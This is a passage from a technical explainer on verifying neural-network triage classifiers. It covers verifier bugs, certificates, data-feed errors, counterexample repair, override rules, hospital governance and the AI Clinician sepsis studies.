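Manino and colleagues tested how well current tools verify neural network code. They ran eight software verifiers on 912 C programs for which they already knew the correct result. Some programs contained a single mathematical function and others a whole network. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

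| Type of program | Number | Average share a tool solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% |
| Activation functions, such as ReLU | 57 | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% |
| Networks built for the test | 380 | 6% to 10%, depending on the type |
| Networks from the verifier contest | 331 | 0% to 3%, depending on the type |

Overall, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3% and none in the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, although they ran it unmodified. PeSCo was the only tool to report false properties as proved, which it did 10 times.

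Some of the contest networks are about the size of a triage classifier, with 4 to 8 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems on these networks, and the other seven tools solved none. A hospital therefore can't yet expect a software verifier to check its whole network, and a proof in exact arithmetic with a generous margin is more practical.

### Mistakes in the verifier

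A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. Apart from SobolBox, the tools in the 2025 contest gave only 7 incorrect results under the strict rule, against more than 11,000 accepted ones. The true number of errors could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and normally discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Troxell and colleagues avoided this problem by building 225 test problems where the property is known to hold. Marabou wrongly reported a violation in five, NeuralSAT in two and nnenum in one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported no false violations, but neither solved every problem. Many of the false violations came from numerical tolerances, in problems where the region stopped just short of a real counterexample.

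A false proof is more dangerous than a false alarm. Every property in these 225 problems was true, so they could not reveal a false proof. In a separate test, the researchers made each region slightly too large, so that its property was false. One popular verifier, which they do not name, still reported some of these properties as proved.

The bug affected conditions joined by "or". The verifier should have reported a proof only after ruling out every alternative. In one optional preliminary step, it apparently returned the result for only the last alternative.

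The oxygen query has this form, with one alternative for "urgent" and one for "can wait". Suppose the network classes some patients with low oxygen as "urgent" but none as "can wait". A verifier with this bug could rule out the last alternative, "can wait", and declare the limit proved. The developers have since fixed the bug.

Running a second verifier is an easy way to catch such mistakes, provided the two tools don't share the fault. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, for example, both use the commercial solver Gurobi for some calculations, so a fault in Gurobi could affect both.

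### Proofs that a small program can check

A better safeguard is for the verifier to produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. The version of the earlier two-input network that obeys the limit illustrates this. In its region, d, which rises as oxygen falls, is at least 0.75, and h, which rises with heart rate, is at least 0.

A counterexample would have to satisfy all the conditions in one of these two cases:

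| Case | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| a₂ is zero | d + h ≤ 0.7 (the score is 0 or less) | 1 |
| | d − h ≤ 0.7 (a₂ is zero) | 1 |
| | −d ≤ −0.75 (edge of the region) | 2 |
| a₂ is active | 0.5d + 1.5h ≤ 0.35 (the score is 0 or less) | 1 |
| | −d ≤ −0.75 (edge of the region) | 0.5 |
| | −h ≤ 0 (edge of the region) | 1.5 |

The checker multiplies each condition by the number beside it and adds the results in each case. The d and h terms cancel, leaving 0 ≤ −0.1 in the first case and 0 ≤ −0.025 in the second. Both are impossible, so neither case contains a counterexample. A similar sum shows that a₁ is never zero in this region.

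Researchers call such a list of multipliers a Farkas certificate. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition. If the checker uses fractions instead of rounded decimals, it makes no rounding errors. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes how to combine such certificates into a proof for a whole region. Each split must cover every possibility, and each piece needs its own certificate. The paper outlines experiments but is mainly a theoretical design.

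The main practical difficulty is the size of the proofs. A certificate needs a list of multipliers for every piece at the end of a branch, and a hard problem can have hundreds of thousands of branches. The VNN-COMP organisers say that requiring tools to produce proofs is a longer-term goal.

A certificate protects against a bug in the verifier's search, but not against a wrongly written property. A certificate in exact arithmetic also does not account for rounding on the hospital's computer.

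### The software around the network

A verified network can still misclassify a patient if it receives the wrong numbers. Suppose a software update swaps the oxygen saturation and heart rate columns in the data feed. A patient with a saturation of 84% and a heart rate of 97 is now recorded as having a saturation of 97% and a heart rate of 84. Both values are plausible, so a range check accepts them. The network correctly classifies this record as a well patient's, so the real patient waits despite having low oxygen.

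Unit errors can also produce plausible values. If one system records a child's age in months and another reads it as years, a 30-month-old toddler is treated as a 30-year-old adult. A heart rate of 65 is normal for an adult but worryingly slow for a toddler.

Sometimes the reading is real but belongs to another time or person. A monitor may keep sending its last good value after the finger clip has slipped off, or a nurse may have the wrong patient's record open. The margins for sensor error and the properties for missing values don't help, because the network receives a plausible number that doesn't describe the patient's current state.

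The output has to pass through software too. The network may return "emergency", but an error in the waiting-list program can still leave the patient at the bottom of the screen.

Conversion errors have caused disasters outside medicine. Manino and colleagues cite the loss of a $370 million rocket in flight and the deaths of military personnel after an air-defence missile failed. They give no figure for hospital triage, but if a data error hid just one patient's low reading a year, the hospital would have as many failures as with the unverified classifier in the earlier testing example.

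Hospitals can reduce these risks with ordinary engineering:

- The software can attach a time and a patient identifier to every reading, and reject readings that are too old or belong to someone else.
- It can compare a digital fingerprint of the deployed network file with that of the verified one.
- Staff can regularly send a fictitious patient with low oxygen through the complete system and check that the alarm appears on the nurse's screen.

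Software verifiers also work better on the code that converts units and matches records than on a network. Programmers already use these verifiers to find bugs in industrial software or prove there are none.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

A property can be too narrow. A patient who arrives by ambulance on oxygen may have a saturation of 95% that would fall below 85% without the oxygen. A limit based only on the saturation reading does not apply to this patient. The hospital would need an input for supplementary oxygen and a separate rule for patients who receive it.

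The limit can also be too broad. Suppose that 1,000 of the department's 50,000 patients a year have a saturation above 85% but no higher than 90%. Raising the limit from 85% to 90% would classify all of them as emergencies. If the department has 3,000 critically ill patients a year, this could increase the number of people at the front of the queue by up to a third and delay care for the others.

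A network that classifies everyone as an emergency satisfies every rule that requires a classifier to raise a patient's urgency. But among 10,000 patients of whom 600 are critically ill, it over-triages the other 9,400, so its ranking is useless. Such a network is also easy to verify. Troxell and colleagues' test problems include networks whose first layers map every input in the region to the same values. Four of the five verifiers proved all five of these problems, in an average of 4 to 6 seconds.

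A hospital should therefore read a proof together with the over-triage rate on real patients. It can also use the verifier to check a few limits on over-triage, for example that the classifier never labels a healthy young adult as an emergency when their readings are normal and they only want a repeat prescription. These limits have to be narrow, because some very ill patients have normal vital signs.

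An error in a formula can be harder to see. Manino and colleagues found one in a published proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof needed a condition that would force an input x between 0 and 1 to be close to one end or the other:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. But every x from 0 to 1 satisfies this condition. At x = 0.5, for instance, both ReLUs are 0. Manino and colleagues give a replacement that works, x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only at 0 and 1.

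A clinical property could contain a similar mistake and rule out none of the outputs it was meant to rule out. Engineers can check for this by running the verifier on a network they built to break the limit. If the verifier reports a proof, the property or the verifier has an error.

Clinical rules also change, but a proof that a classifier follows the old rule remains mathematically valid. The corrections to the ESI handbook show that even a printed threshold can be wrong. Each property should therefore list the guideline edition it comes from and a clinician responsible for reviewing it.

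### Patients outside the region

A proof about low oxygen does not cover a patient having a stroke with normal vital signs. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the oxygen limit covers only 20 of the 600 who are critically ill, or about 3%. For the other 580, the hospital still depends on the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

More limits would cover more patients. If the network has an input for sudden weakness on one side of the body, the hospital can require "emergency" whenever that input is 1. But this limit works only if the nurse records the weakness. If the nurse enters a stroke patient's complaint as "dizziness", the patient is outside that region too.

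The hospital can estimate what share of critically ill patients the proofs cover by counting how many in its past records fall within at least one verified region. This estimate has the usual weaknesses of sampling. The number of proved properties is not a measure of coverage, since even fifty may cover few of the patients who die.

### Do proofs give false confidence?

One objection to verification is that people will take "mathematically proved" to mean "safe". A manager may then spend less on testing, or a nurse may hesitate to overrule the computer. The gaps above make this objection serious. Troxell and colleagues warn that a false proof can lead practitioners to believe a model is certifiably safe when it isn't. Szász and colleagues argue that the verifiers they know of cannot guarantee the safety of deployed networks. Even a correct proof can mislead if the hospital knows only that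 the classifier "passed verification".

The reply is that a proof has an exact scope, which anyone can inspect. Compare two descriptions of the same classifier:

- "The classifier was 94% accurate on past patients."
- "For every adult record with a saturation from 50% to 85% and the other inputs within the listed ranges, this network file ranks 'emergency' first by at least 0.001 in exact arithmetic."

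The accuracy figure depends on how closely future patients resemble past ones, which is hard to judge. The proof does not cover accuracy, but clinicians and engineers can see that it excludes children and readings below 50% and does not model rounding.

Stating exactly what a proof covers helps prevent overconfidence only if the full statement reaches the people who rely on it. Most nurses will never open a property file, and a screen that shows only a "verified" badge may still make them overconfident. The hospital has to state the scope in clinical language wherever it mentions the proof, and give the under-triage and over-triage rates beside it.

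Knowing exactly what a proof covers also helps after a failure. If a patient with a saturation of 84% ends up in the waiting room despite a proof, investigators can run the network on the stored record. If it returns "emergency", they should look at the software that displays the result. If it returns anything else, they can check whether the stored saturation was 84% and whether every other reading was in range. They need to suspect rounding, a changed network file or a bug in the verifier only if the record passes both checks.

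## What to do when the verifier finds a violation

The right remedy depends on how many other patients the classifier would fail and on whether the limit was sensible. A single counterexample doesn't show either, so developers should find out both before they change any weights.

### Judging the counterexample

Suppose the verifier returns a record of an adult with an oxygen saturation of 84%, a heart rate of 52 and a temperature of 25°C, whom the network classifies as able to wait. An engineer first runs the record through the deployed software to rule out a rounding effect or a bug in the verifier. A clinician then assesses the record as if it described a real patient.

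The implausible temperature may not matter, because verifiers often return values at the edge of a range. The engineer can change the temperature to 36.8°C and run the network again. If the network still classifies the patient as able to wait, the failure does not depend on the temperature, and the record now describes a realistic patient, such as someone with pneumonia who takes a beta-blocker.

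If the failure occurs only with impossible readings, the developers can exclude those readings and rerun the verifier, provided the software also rejects records that contain them.

Sometimes the violation involves a realistic patient, and the clinicians agree with the network's output. In that case, the limit is wrong, like the aircraft rule that researchers later judged unnecessary. The clinicians should write their reason as an exception that the software can check, such as a documented lower oxygen target. Otherwise, they may excuse each failure after seeing it.

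Violations also differ in severity. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, group a network's outputs into levels and check each level separately. In one of their examples, a robot that reads road signs mistakes a yield sign for a stop sign. This is an error, but both signs call for caution, unlike a speed-limit sign.

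A hospital could check the strict rule "always an emergency" and then the weaker rule "never able to wait". The second check may need no extra computation. If the verifier's ranges for the "emergency" and "urgent" scores overlap but both lie above the range for "can wait", it has already ruled out "can wait", the worst error.

### Measuring how much of the region fails

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that knowing only that a network violates a property is often not enough to judge the network. The violation rate, which is the share of the region where the network breaks the property, is more useful.

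*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes an exact way to calculate how much of the region fails. A program keeps halving any piece of the region that contains both failing and correct inputs. When no mixed pieces remain, it adds up the sizes of the pieces that fail completely.

In the earlier toy model, which lets a slow pulse offset low oxygen, the estimate improves as the program divides the region more finely. The region here covers saturations from 70% to 85% and heart rates from 40 to 180. Dividing each range into four equal parts shows only that at most 25% of the region fails. With 16 parts per range, the share must lie between 7.0% and 12.9%, and with 64, between 9.1% and 10.5%. The true share is 9.8%. The edge of the failing part slopes, so rectangular pieces never fit it exactly, and the program has to stop at a chosen precision.

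Counting counterexamples exactly is even harder than finding one. It is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a logic puzzle like 3-SAT. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) compares exact counting with faster approximations on aircraft networks. Each method had to find a set of boxes describing all the inputs for which a network gives a particular instruction.

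| Method | Boxes | Share of those inputs covered | Share of the boxes that is wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP, a sound approximation | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| RF-ProVe, the researchers' own method | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

RF-ProVe runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to separate the inputs of interest from the rest. Each branch of a tree ends in a box. The program keeps the boxes that appear to contain only inputs of interest and tests each one on fresh samples. To be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of a box is right, it needs

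n = ln 0.001/ln 0.995 ≈ 1,379

samples without an exception, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This step matters on harder problems. On one flight-control task, 3.4% of the returned volume was wrong without it and 0.3% with it.

Since the method starts from random inputs, it can miss a very small fault. Developers who already have a counterexample can apply the method to a narrow region around it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the sound method, PREMAP, to convolutional networks.

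A clinician can read a box such as "saturation 80–85%, heart rate 40–58, any temperature". The hospital can count how many past patients fall inside the boxes, which matters more than the share of the region the boxes cover.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The most obvious remedy is to label the counterexample "emergency", add it to the training data and train the network further. The verifier then checks the new network, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds a proof.

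Correcting one patient may leave similar patients misclassified. Recall the toy model, which raises the alarm when z is at least 0:

z = −3.2 + 0.28 × (95 − S) + 0.05 × (H − 80)

Raising the constant from −3.2 to −2.58 corrects the decision for patient D, who has a saturation of 84% and a heart rate of 70. But a patient with the same saturation and a heart rate of 50 still has to wait.

Suppose the verifier instead returns the worst patient in the region, who has a saturation of 85%, a heart rate of 40 and a z of −2.4. Raising the constant to −0.8 repairs the whole region, but it also classifies anyone with a normal saturation of 95% and a heart rate of 96 or more as an emergency. The original heart rate threshold at that saturation was 144. Raising the weight on oxygen from 0.28 to 0.52 repairs the same region without changing the classification of any patient at 95%. Developers therefore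 need to mix the counterexamples with ordinary records, so that training is more likely to produce the second repair.

The cycle of verification and repair may never end. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter proved that, under mild assumptions, it always ends for linear models and single ReLU units if the verifier returns the worst counterexample each time. They also proved that it can run forever for neural networks if the region is unbounded. Clinical regions are bounded, and it is still unknown whether the cycle always ends for neural networks on bounded regions.

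Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, and the cycle is then not guaranteed to end for any type of model. In the researchers' experiments, however, it always ended, and stopping early usually made it faster.

Training on whole failing areas can help. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) tested this on small networks that classify whether a machine can stay safe from its current position and speed. Such a network must never classify an unsafe state as safe, but it should classify as many safe states correctly as possible. Triage has a similar trade-off between obeying a limit and avoiding over-triage.

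The researchers compared retraining on single counterexamples found by gradient search with retraining on samples from the failing boxes that decision trees identified. In both cases, a complete verifier had to prove that the final network had no violations.

| Machine | Safe states approved, single counterexamples | Safe states approved, failing boxes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 → 108 seconds |
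| Cart balancing a pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 → 1,970 seconds |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 → 1,732 seconds |
| Model racing car | No proof within 150 minutes | 61.6% | 1,729 seconds with boxes |

These are averages over three training runs that varied widely, and the difference for the cart is well within that variation. Clement and colleagues think boxes helped less there because the failing area has curved edges. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no proved network within 5,000 training steps, while using the boxes produced one in about 2,100.

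### Adding the limit to the training loss

Instead of waiting for counterexamples, developers can penalise violations from the start. Let b be a lower bound on the emergency score's lead over the other classes, for every patient in the region. Training then minimises

L = average cross-entropy + λ × max(0, −b)

where λ sets how much the limit counts relative to accuracy. If b becomes positive, the penalty disappears and the bound is itself a proof. If the developers compute the penalty only from sampled patients, a penalty of zero proves nothing about the others.

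This kind of training can lower accuracy. Leino and colleagues tested one such method, ART, on the 45 aircraft networks, 36 of which broke at least one rule. ART made all 45 safe, but average accuracy on the 36 fell from 100% to 94.4%. (The original networks scored 100% because their own outputs were used as the correct answers.) Accuracy on the nine networks that were already safe also fell, to 94.3%. This may be because a loose bound can be negative even when a network obeys the rule, so training keeps changing weights that need no change.

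Training may also end before the penalty reaches zero. On a network that predicts vehicle collisions, ART raised the number of guaranteed properties from 328 to 481 of 500, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%.

### Repairing selected weights

Retraining can change every weight, and *PRUNE* (2025) notes that it isn't guaranteed to remove the error or avoid creating new ones. Other methods change only a few weights or add a small "patch" network that acts only near the fault.

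The last layer is the easiest to repair, because its output is a plain weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

Here h₁ to hₙ are the values of the last hidden units. Bound propagation gives each a range that holds for every patient in the region. A solver then looks for the smallest weight change that keeps the score positive for all values within those ranges. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this as its basic method, applied to fairness rules. The repair holds for the whole region, but loose ranges can make the solver change the weights more than necessary or find no solution.

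Which weight the repair changes matters as much as the guarantee that the network meets the limit. Changing one weight from 2 to 0.5 repaired the two-input network in the verifier section, and any value below 1 would have worked. Among patients with a heart rate of at least 60, this repair affects only those with a saturation below 86%. Adding 0.31 to the final score would also satisfy the limit, but the network would then class healthy people as emergencies.

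*WARP* (2026), a method for language models, finds a minimal change to one layer that corrects a list of failed examples and keeps the right answers on another list. Its guarantee covers each repaired example rather than a region around it, so a triage classifier repaired this way could still fail on a patient with slightly different readings.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) comes closer to what a hospital needs. For networks with one hidden layer, it proves that an edit removed one behaviour throughout a region and kept another behaviour throughout a second region. In triage, the first proof could show that the classifier no longer breaks the oxygen limit in the first region, and the second could show that healthy young adults with minor complaints still wait.

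Finding a repair is harder in theory than checking one, because a single set of weights has to work for every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) also points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round them, so developers should verify the rounded network. They should also measure its accuracy on all patients, since Leino and colleagues warn that weight repair can reduce accuracy outside the region it was meant to fix.

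### Networks that are monotone by construction

Developers can also choose a design that makes certain faults impossible. If a network reads the oxygen deficit, 100 − S, and every weight between this input and the emergency score is zero or positive, a larger deficit can never lower the score, because a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. A vital sign that is dangerous at both extremes, such as heart rate, needs two inputs, such as the beats per minute above 100 and the beats per minute below 60.

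This makes the oxygen limit very easy to check, though it does not enforce it. If the network is monotone in every reading, the lowest emergency score in the region belongs to the patient with a saturation of exactly 85% and the most reassuring value for everything else. Running the network on that patient shows whether anyone in the region breaks the limit. With 20 possible complaints, the hospital needs 20 runs, one for each complaint.

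The simplest version of this design is restrictive because each point of lost saturation has to add at least as much to the score as the previous one. More complex designs avoid this restriction by combining maximums and minimums.

How much a constraint affects accuracy depends on the data. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton constrained their glucose networks with little loss of accuracy. A monotone triage network can't reproduce the misleading patterns that treatment leaves in hospital records, so it may score slightly worse on a test set made from those records and still be safer for patients.

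### A self-correcting output layer

Leino and colleagues leave the network's weights alone and add a final layer that corrects its answers. For each patient, the layer works through these steps:

1. It finds the rules that apply to the patient's readings.
2. If the network's scores already satisfy them, it passes the scores on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it looks for an order of the classes that satisfies all the rules at once.
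4. It rearranges the existing scores into that order, keeping the network's first choice if the rules allow it.

Suppose a patient with an oxygen saturation of 84% gets scores of 1.2 for "emergency", 0.4 for "urgent" and 2.0 for "can wait". The oxygen limit requires "emergency" to have the highest score, so the layer swaps the scores for "emergency" and "can wait" and leaves "urgent" at 0.4.

The guarantee holds for any network, whatever its size or weights. If the rules conflict for a patient, the layer returns no answer instead of breaking a rule.

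The corrected aircraft networks were all safe and kept their 100% accuracy, and the collision network satisfied all 500 properties and kept its 99.9% accuracy. This comparison with ART somewhat favors the layer, because no test case required the layer to change a network's first choice. In triage it would sometimes have to, and each change would either prevent an under-triage or cause an over-triage.

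The layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per input, even for an image network with about 24 million parameters. Leino and colleagues also tried training networks with the layer attached, but found no clear benefit.

### Why not just write an if-statement?

If the hospital already knows the limit, a programmer can enforce it in a few lines and leave the network unverified:

```
if saturation <= 85:
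    urgency = "emergency"
else:
    urgency = network(patient)
```

There is a strong case for enforcing the limit with an if-statement. A nurse can read the rule, and it works whatever the network outputs. It also works with language models and other systems too large for an exact verifier. It does not affect patients above 85%, and it stays in force when the supplier changes the network. Infusion pumps enforce their hard limits in much the same way. A verifier needs a property file, specialist staff and perhaps days of computing to establish what the if-statement guarantees immediately. The hospital could spend the money on checking its data feeds instead, since swapped columns would defeat both a verified network and an if-statement.

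This argument is right for a single threshold. A hospital should install the override even if a verifier has proved that the network obeys the limit, because the override also protects against a bug in the verifier or an unannounced change to the network. But the override corrects only the cases it covers, and a counterexample is often a sign of a wider fault.

**Just outside the threshold.** Suppose that a result of 6.5 or more from the earlier oxygen formula, ReLU(95 − S) − 1.5 × ReLU(88 − S), means "emergency".

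| Saturation | Formula | Final class with the override |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 7 | Emergency |
| 87% | 6.5 | Emergency |
| 86% | 6 | Can wait |
| 85% | 5.5 | Emergency (override) |

The patient whose oxygen is at 86% still waits behind the one at 88%. The override makes every test of the oxygen limit pass, so it may make this fault harder to notice. Raising the threshold to 86% would fix this case, but we know to choose 86% only because the table shows where the fault ends. In a network with eight inputs, finding where the fault ends requires a verifier or one of the methods for measuring the failing area.

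An if-statement can't enforce monotonicity, because it examines one patient at a time and monotonicity compares two. Leino and colleagues' layer has the same restriction. For a single reading such as saturation, the software can instead run the network at the patient's value and at every higher whole number up to 100%, then use the most urgent class it finds. At 86%, this takes 15 runs and corrects the error in the table. But enforcing monotonicity this way for eight readings with 100 values each could take up to 10^16 runs per patient.

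Clinicians can easily write a rule for one dangerous combination of readings, such as "saturation of 90% or below and breathing rate of 25 or above". But they can't set sensible thresholds for every combination, because ten readings form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. This is partly why hospitals use a network.

A rule about falling oxygen levels needs earlier readings, so someone has to decide how far apart the readings may be and what to do if one is missing. A rule that depends on what will happen next is harder to handle.

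Clement and colleagues built an override of that kind for a model racing car. Before each steering command, it predicts the car's next state and uses a verified network to check whether the car can stay safe from there. If not, a simple backup controller takes over. No one could have written this override as a fixed threshold. In five simulated runs, the main controller alone collided every time and the backup alone collided four times, but the combination never did. The override replaced the main controller 58% of the time. The proof assumes that the car moves exactly as predicted.

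**Conflicting rules.** Suppose one rule makes every patient with an oxygen saturation at or below 85% an emergency, and another classes lung patients with a documented lower target as "urgent" down to 80%. Both rules apply to such a patient at 83%, and the program's answer depends on which rule comes last. Twelve rules form 66 pairs that could conflict this way.

### Verifying the override

A short list of rules is much easier to verify than a network, as CIV-Bench showed with clinical rule sets. One faulty set in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* had a safety rule that blocked a drug for patients on blood thinners, and a higher-priority rule that allowed it again. In another test, the researchers replaced "or" with "and" in a guideline that calls for treating severe high blood pressure in pregnancy if the upper pressure is at least 160 or the lower at least 110. The solver found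 a patient with only one severe reading whom the altered program left untreated.

The four-line override above can fail when a reading is missing. In many programming languages, a comparison with a missing number returns "false", so the override would not trigger for a patient with no saturation reading. The patient would go to the network, which might receive a filled-in value of 97%. A verifier would find this error if someone had written a property for missing readings.

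The hospital can also verify the rules and the network together. The rules determine the class in part of the region, so the verifier only has to check the network in the rest. It can then prove, for example, that no patient at 86% gets a less urgent class than an otherwise identical patient at 88%.

### New weights need a new proof

If the supplier retrains the network on last year's patients, removes small weights to save memory or stores the weights with fewer digits, the old proof no longer applies.

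The old proof can still save work. Branch and bound records how it split the region and which pieces it proved. An incremental verifier starts from the proved pieces and calculates new bounds for them, skipping the larger pieces that were inconclusive last time. The earlier proof by halving the heart-rate range took four splits and produced nine pieces in all, five of which it proved. For a slightly changed network, the verifier may need to check only those five. If the bound for a piece is no longer positive, the verifier splits that piece further.

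Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, also use the old record to decide what to check first. Their program, Olive, starts with the pieces where a counterexample seems most likely, judging by the old bounds and the number of splits. They tested it on 1,445 robustness problems with 15 altered image networks, including some with pruned or rounded weights. Olive gained the most speed when the altered network broke the property, and was about as fast as an earlier incremental verifier when the property still held. The new network must have the same structure as the old one, so adding an input for supplementary oxygen would mean verifying from scratch.

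*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of splits that the verifier has already proved impossible. Whether a combination is impossible depends on the network's weights, so a verifier can't simply reuse them for a retrained network.

For a small triage network, verifying again from scratch may be fast enough. The networks that Clement and colleagues verified had two layers of 32 units and between two and six inputs, and the final proofs took from 3 to 70 seconds on average, depending on the machine. Before running the verifier, developers can test the new network on every counterexample from earlier versions. This takes a fraction of a second and shows whether retraining has brought back an old fault.

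## What hospitals, standards and regulators ask for

A network that satisfies a clinical limit, or an if-statement that enforces one, only changes a label on a screen. Someone still has to act on the label, and someone has to keep the limit correct as guidelines, sensors and software change. Hospitals have long experience with similar rules in prescribing software and infusion pumps, and with how staff get around them.

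### What a hospital has to decide for each limit

A written record of the invented oxygen limit might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The emergency department's lead consultant, with a named deputy |
| Clinical source | The guideline and edition, or the minutes of the meeting that chose 85% |
| Scope | Adults breathing room air who have no documented lower oxygen target (separate limits cover the others) |
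| Action | Class "emergency", an alert to the nurse in charge, and a clinician with the patient within five minutes |
| Missing reading | The software assigns no class, and a nurse assesses the patient at once |
| Log | The readings, the network's output, the final class, the network version, and who responded and when |
| Review date | Every 12 months, and after any change of sensor, guideline or network |

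A limit without an owner tends to stay unchanged. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) report in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that health systems often lack clear accountability for each AI tool. They recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, a responsible person for each, and a plan for pausing the tool in an emergency. They base this advice on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, not on a comparison of patient outcomes.

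The action that should follow a triage label is easy to overlook, because a correct label can seem sufficient. In one of the studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, 53% of the people an online tool triaged as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Some may not have needed to, but the tool had no way to get them there. By contrast, the standing protocol in the Californian departments that Sax and colleagues studied specified exactly what staff should do for a suspected heart attack, whatever the triage level.

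The hospital also needs a log because it can't rely on complaints. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families are often the first to notice a safety problem, but most patients don't know that software was used in their care.

A review date forces someone to check whether the limit still works. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that the hospital's systems staff counted an alert as successful if it functioned as designed, regardless of its effect on patients or workload. They were reluctant to add new alerts but rarely changed or retired old ones.

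Some old alerts don't work as intended. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert for suicidal patients that used diagnoses from the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission. An oxygen limit could fail similarly if it used a saturation reading from an earlier visit.

### Four limits from a hazard analysis

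The oxygen limit started from a threshold that clinicians already use. Hospitals can also start by listing the ways a system could harm a patient, then write a limit for each. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure.

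The AI Clinician chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from past intensive-care records by reinforcement learning, which looks for the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if the patient had died.

The researchers considered four hazards, because the dose of each of the two treatments can be too low or too high. Experts disagree on the right doses for sepsis, so the team used clinical opinion and the literature to define one clearly dangerous scenario for each hazard. The thresholds use mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) and central venous pressure (a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation), both in mmHg.

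| Unsafe decision | When it applies | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or below, central venous pressure 5 or below | 661 | 53.8% |
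| Maximum fluid dose | Mean arterial pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid already retained | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The researchers then subtracted 30 points, a figure they had found by trial and error, from the reward for every unsafe decision in the training records and retrained the model. Across 984,269 decision points, the clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

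Festor and colleagues describe this as a 12% reduction compared with the clinicians. More than half of that reduction came from the original model, and the penalty removed only 5.7% of its unsafe recommendations.

A penalty works like a soft limit because a large enough expected benefit can outweigh it. For example, if the model predicts a reward of 80 for an unsafe dose and 45 for the best safe one, a penalty of 30 still leaves the unsafe dose ahead, 50 to 45. The AI Clinician selects from only 25 dose combinations, so a program could instead remove the forbidden ones before the model selects, which would reduce the number of unsafe recommendations to zero.

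Whether it should be zero is a clinical question, but these four definitions are probably too broad for a target of zero. Doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after bleeding around the brain, and they may leave low pressure untreated in a dying patient. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but they expect that some remained. They also found that clinicians were more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. If clinicians break a rule more than half the time, either patients are being seriously under-treated or the rule is too broad, and the records alone aren't enough to tell which.

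The retrained model's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for the clinicians. The new score includes the penalties, so a lower value is unsurprising. The researchers did not assess patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions.

### Doctors as the last check

The next question for the AI Clinician was whether doctors would notice unsafe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients, and the advice was unsafe for two of them. The researchers wrote all the advice themselves.

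The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. About six of the 76 unsafe recommendations got past both checks. The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

These conditions made the errors easier for the doctors to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew no one had yet tested the system prospectively. A triage nurse with a full waiting room would probably catch fewer errors, and an under-triaged patient can look much like the others in the queue.

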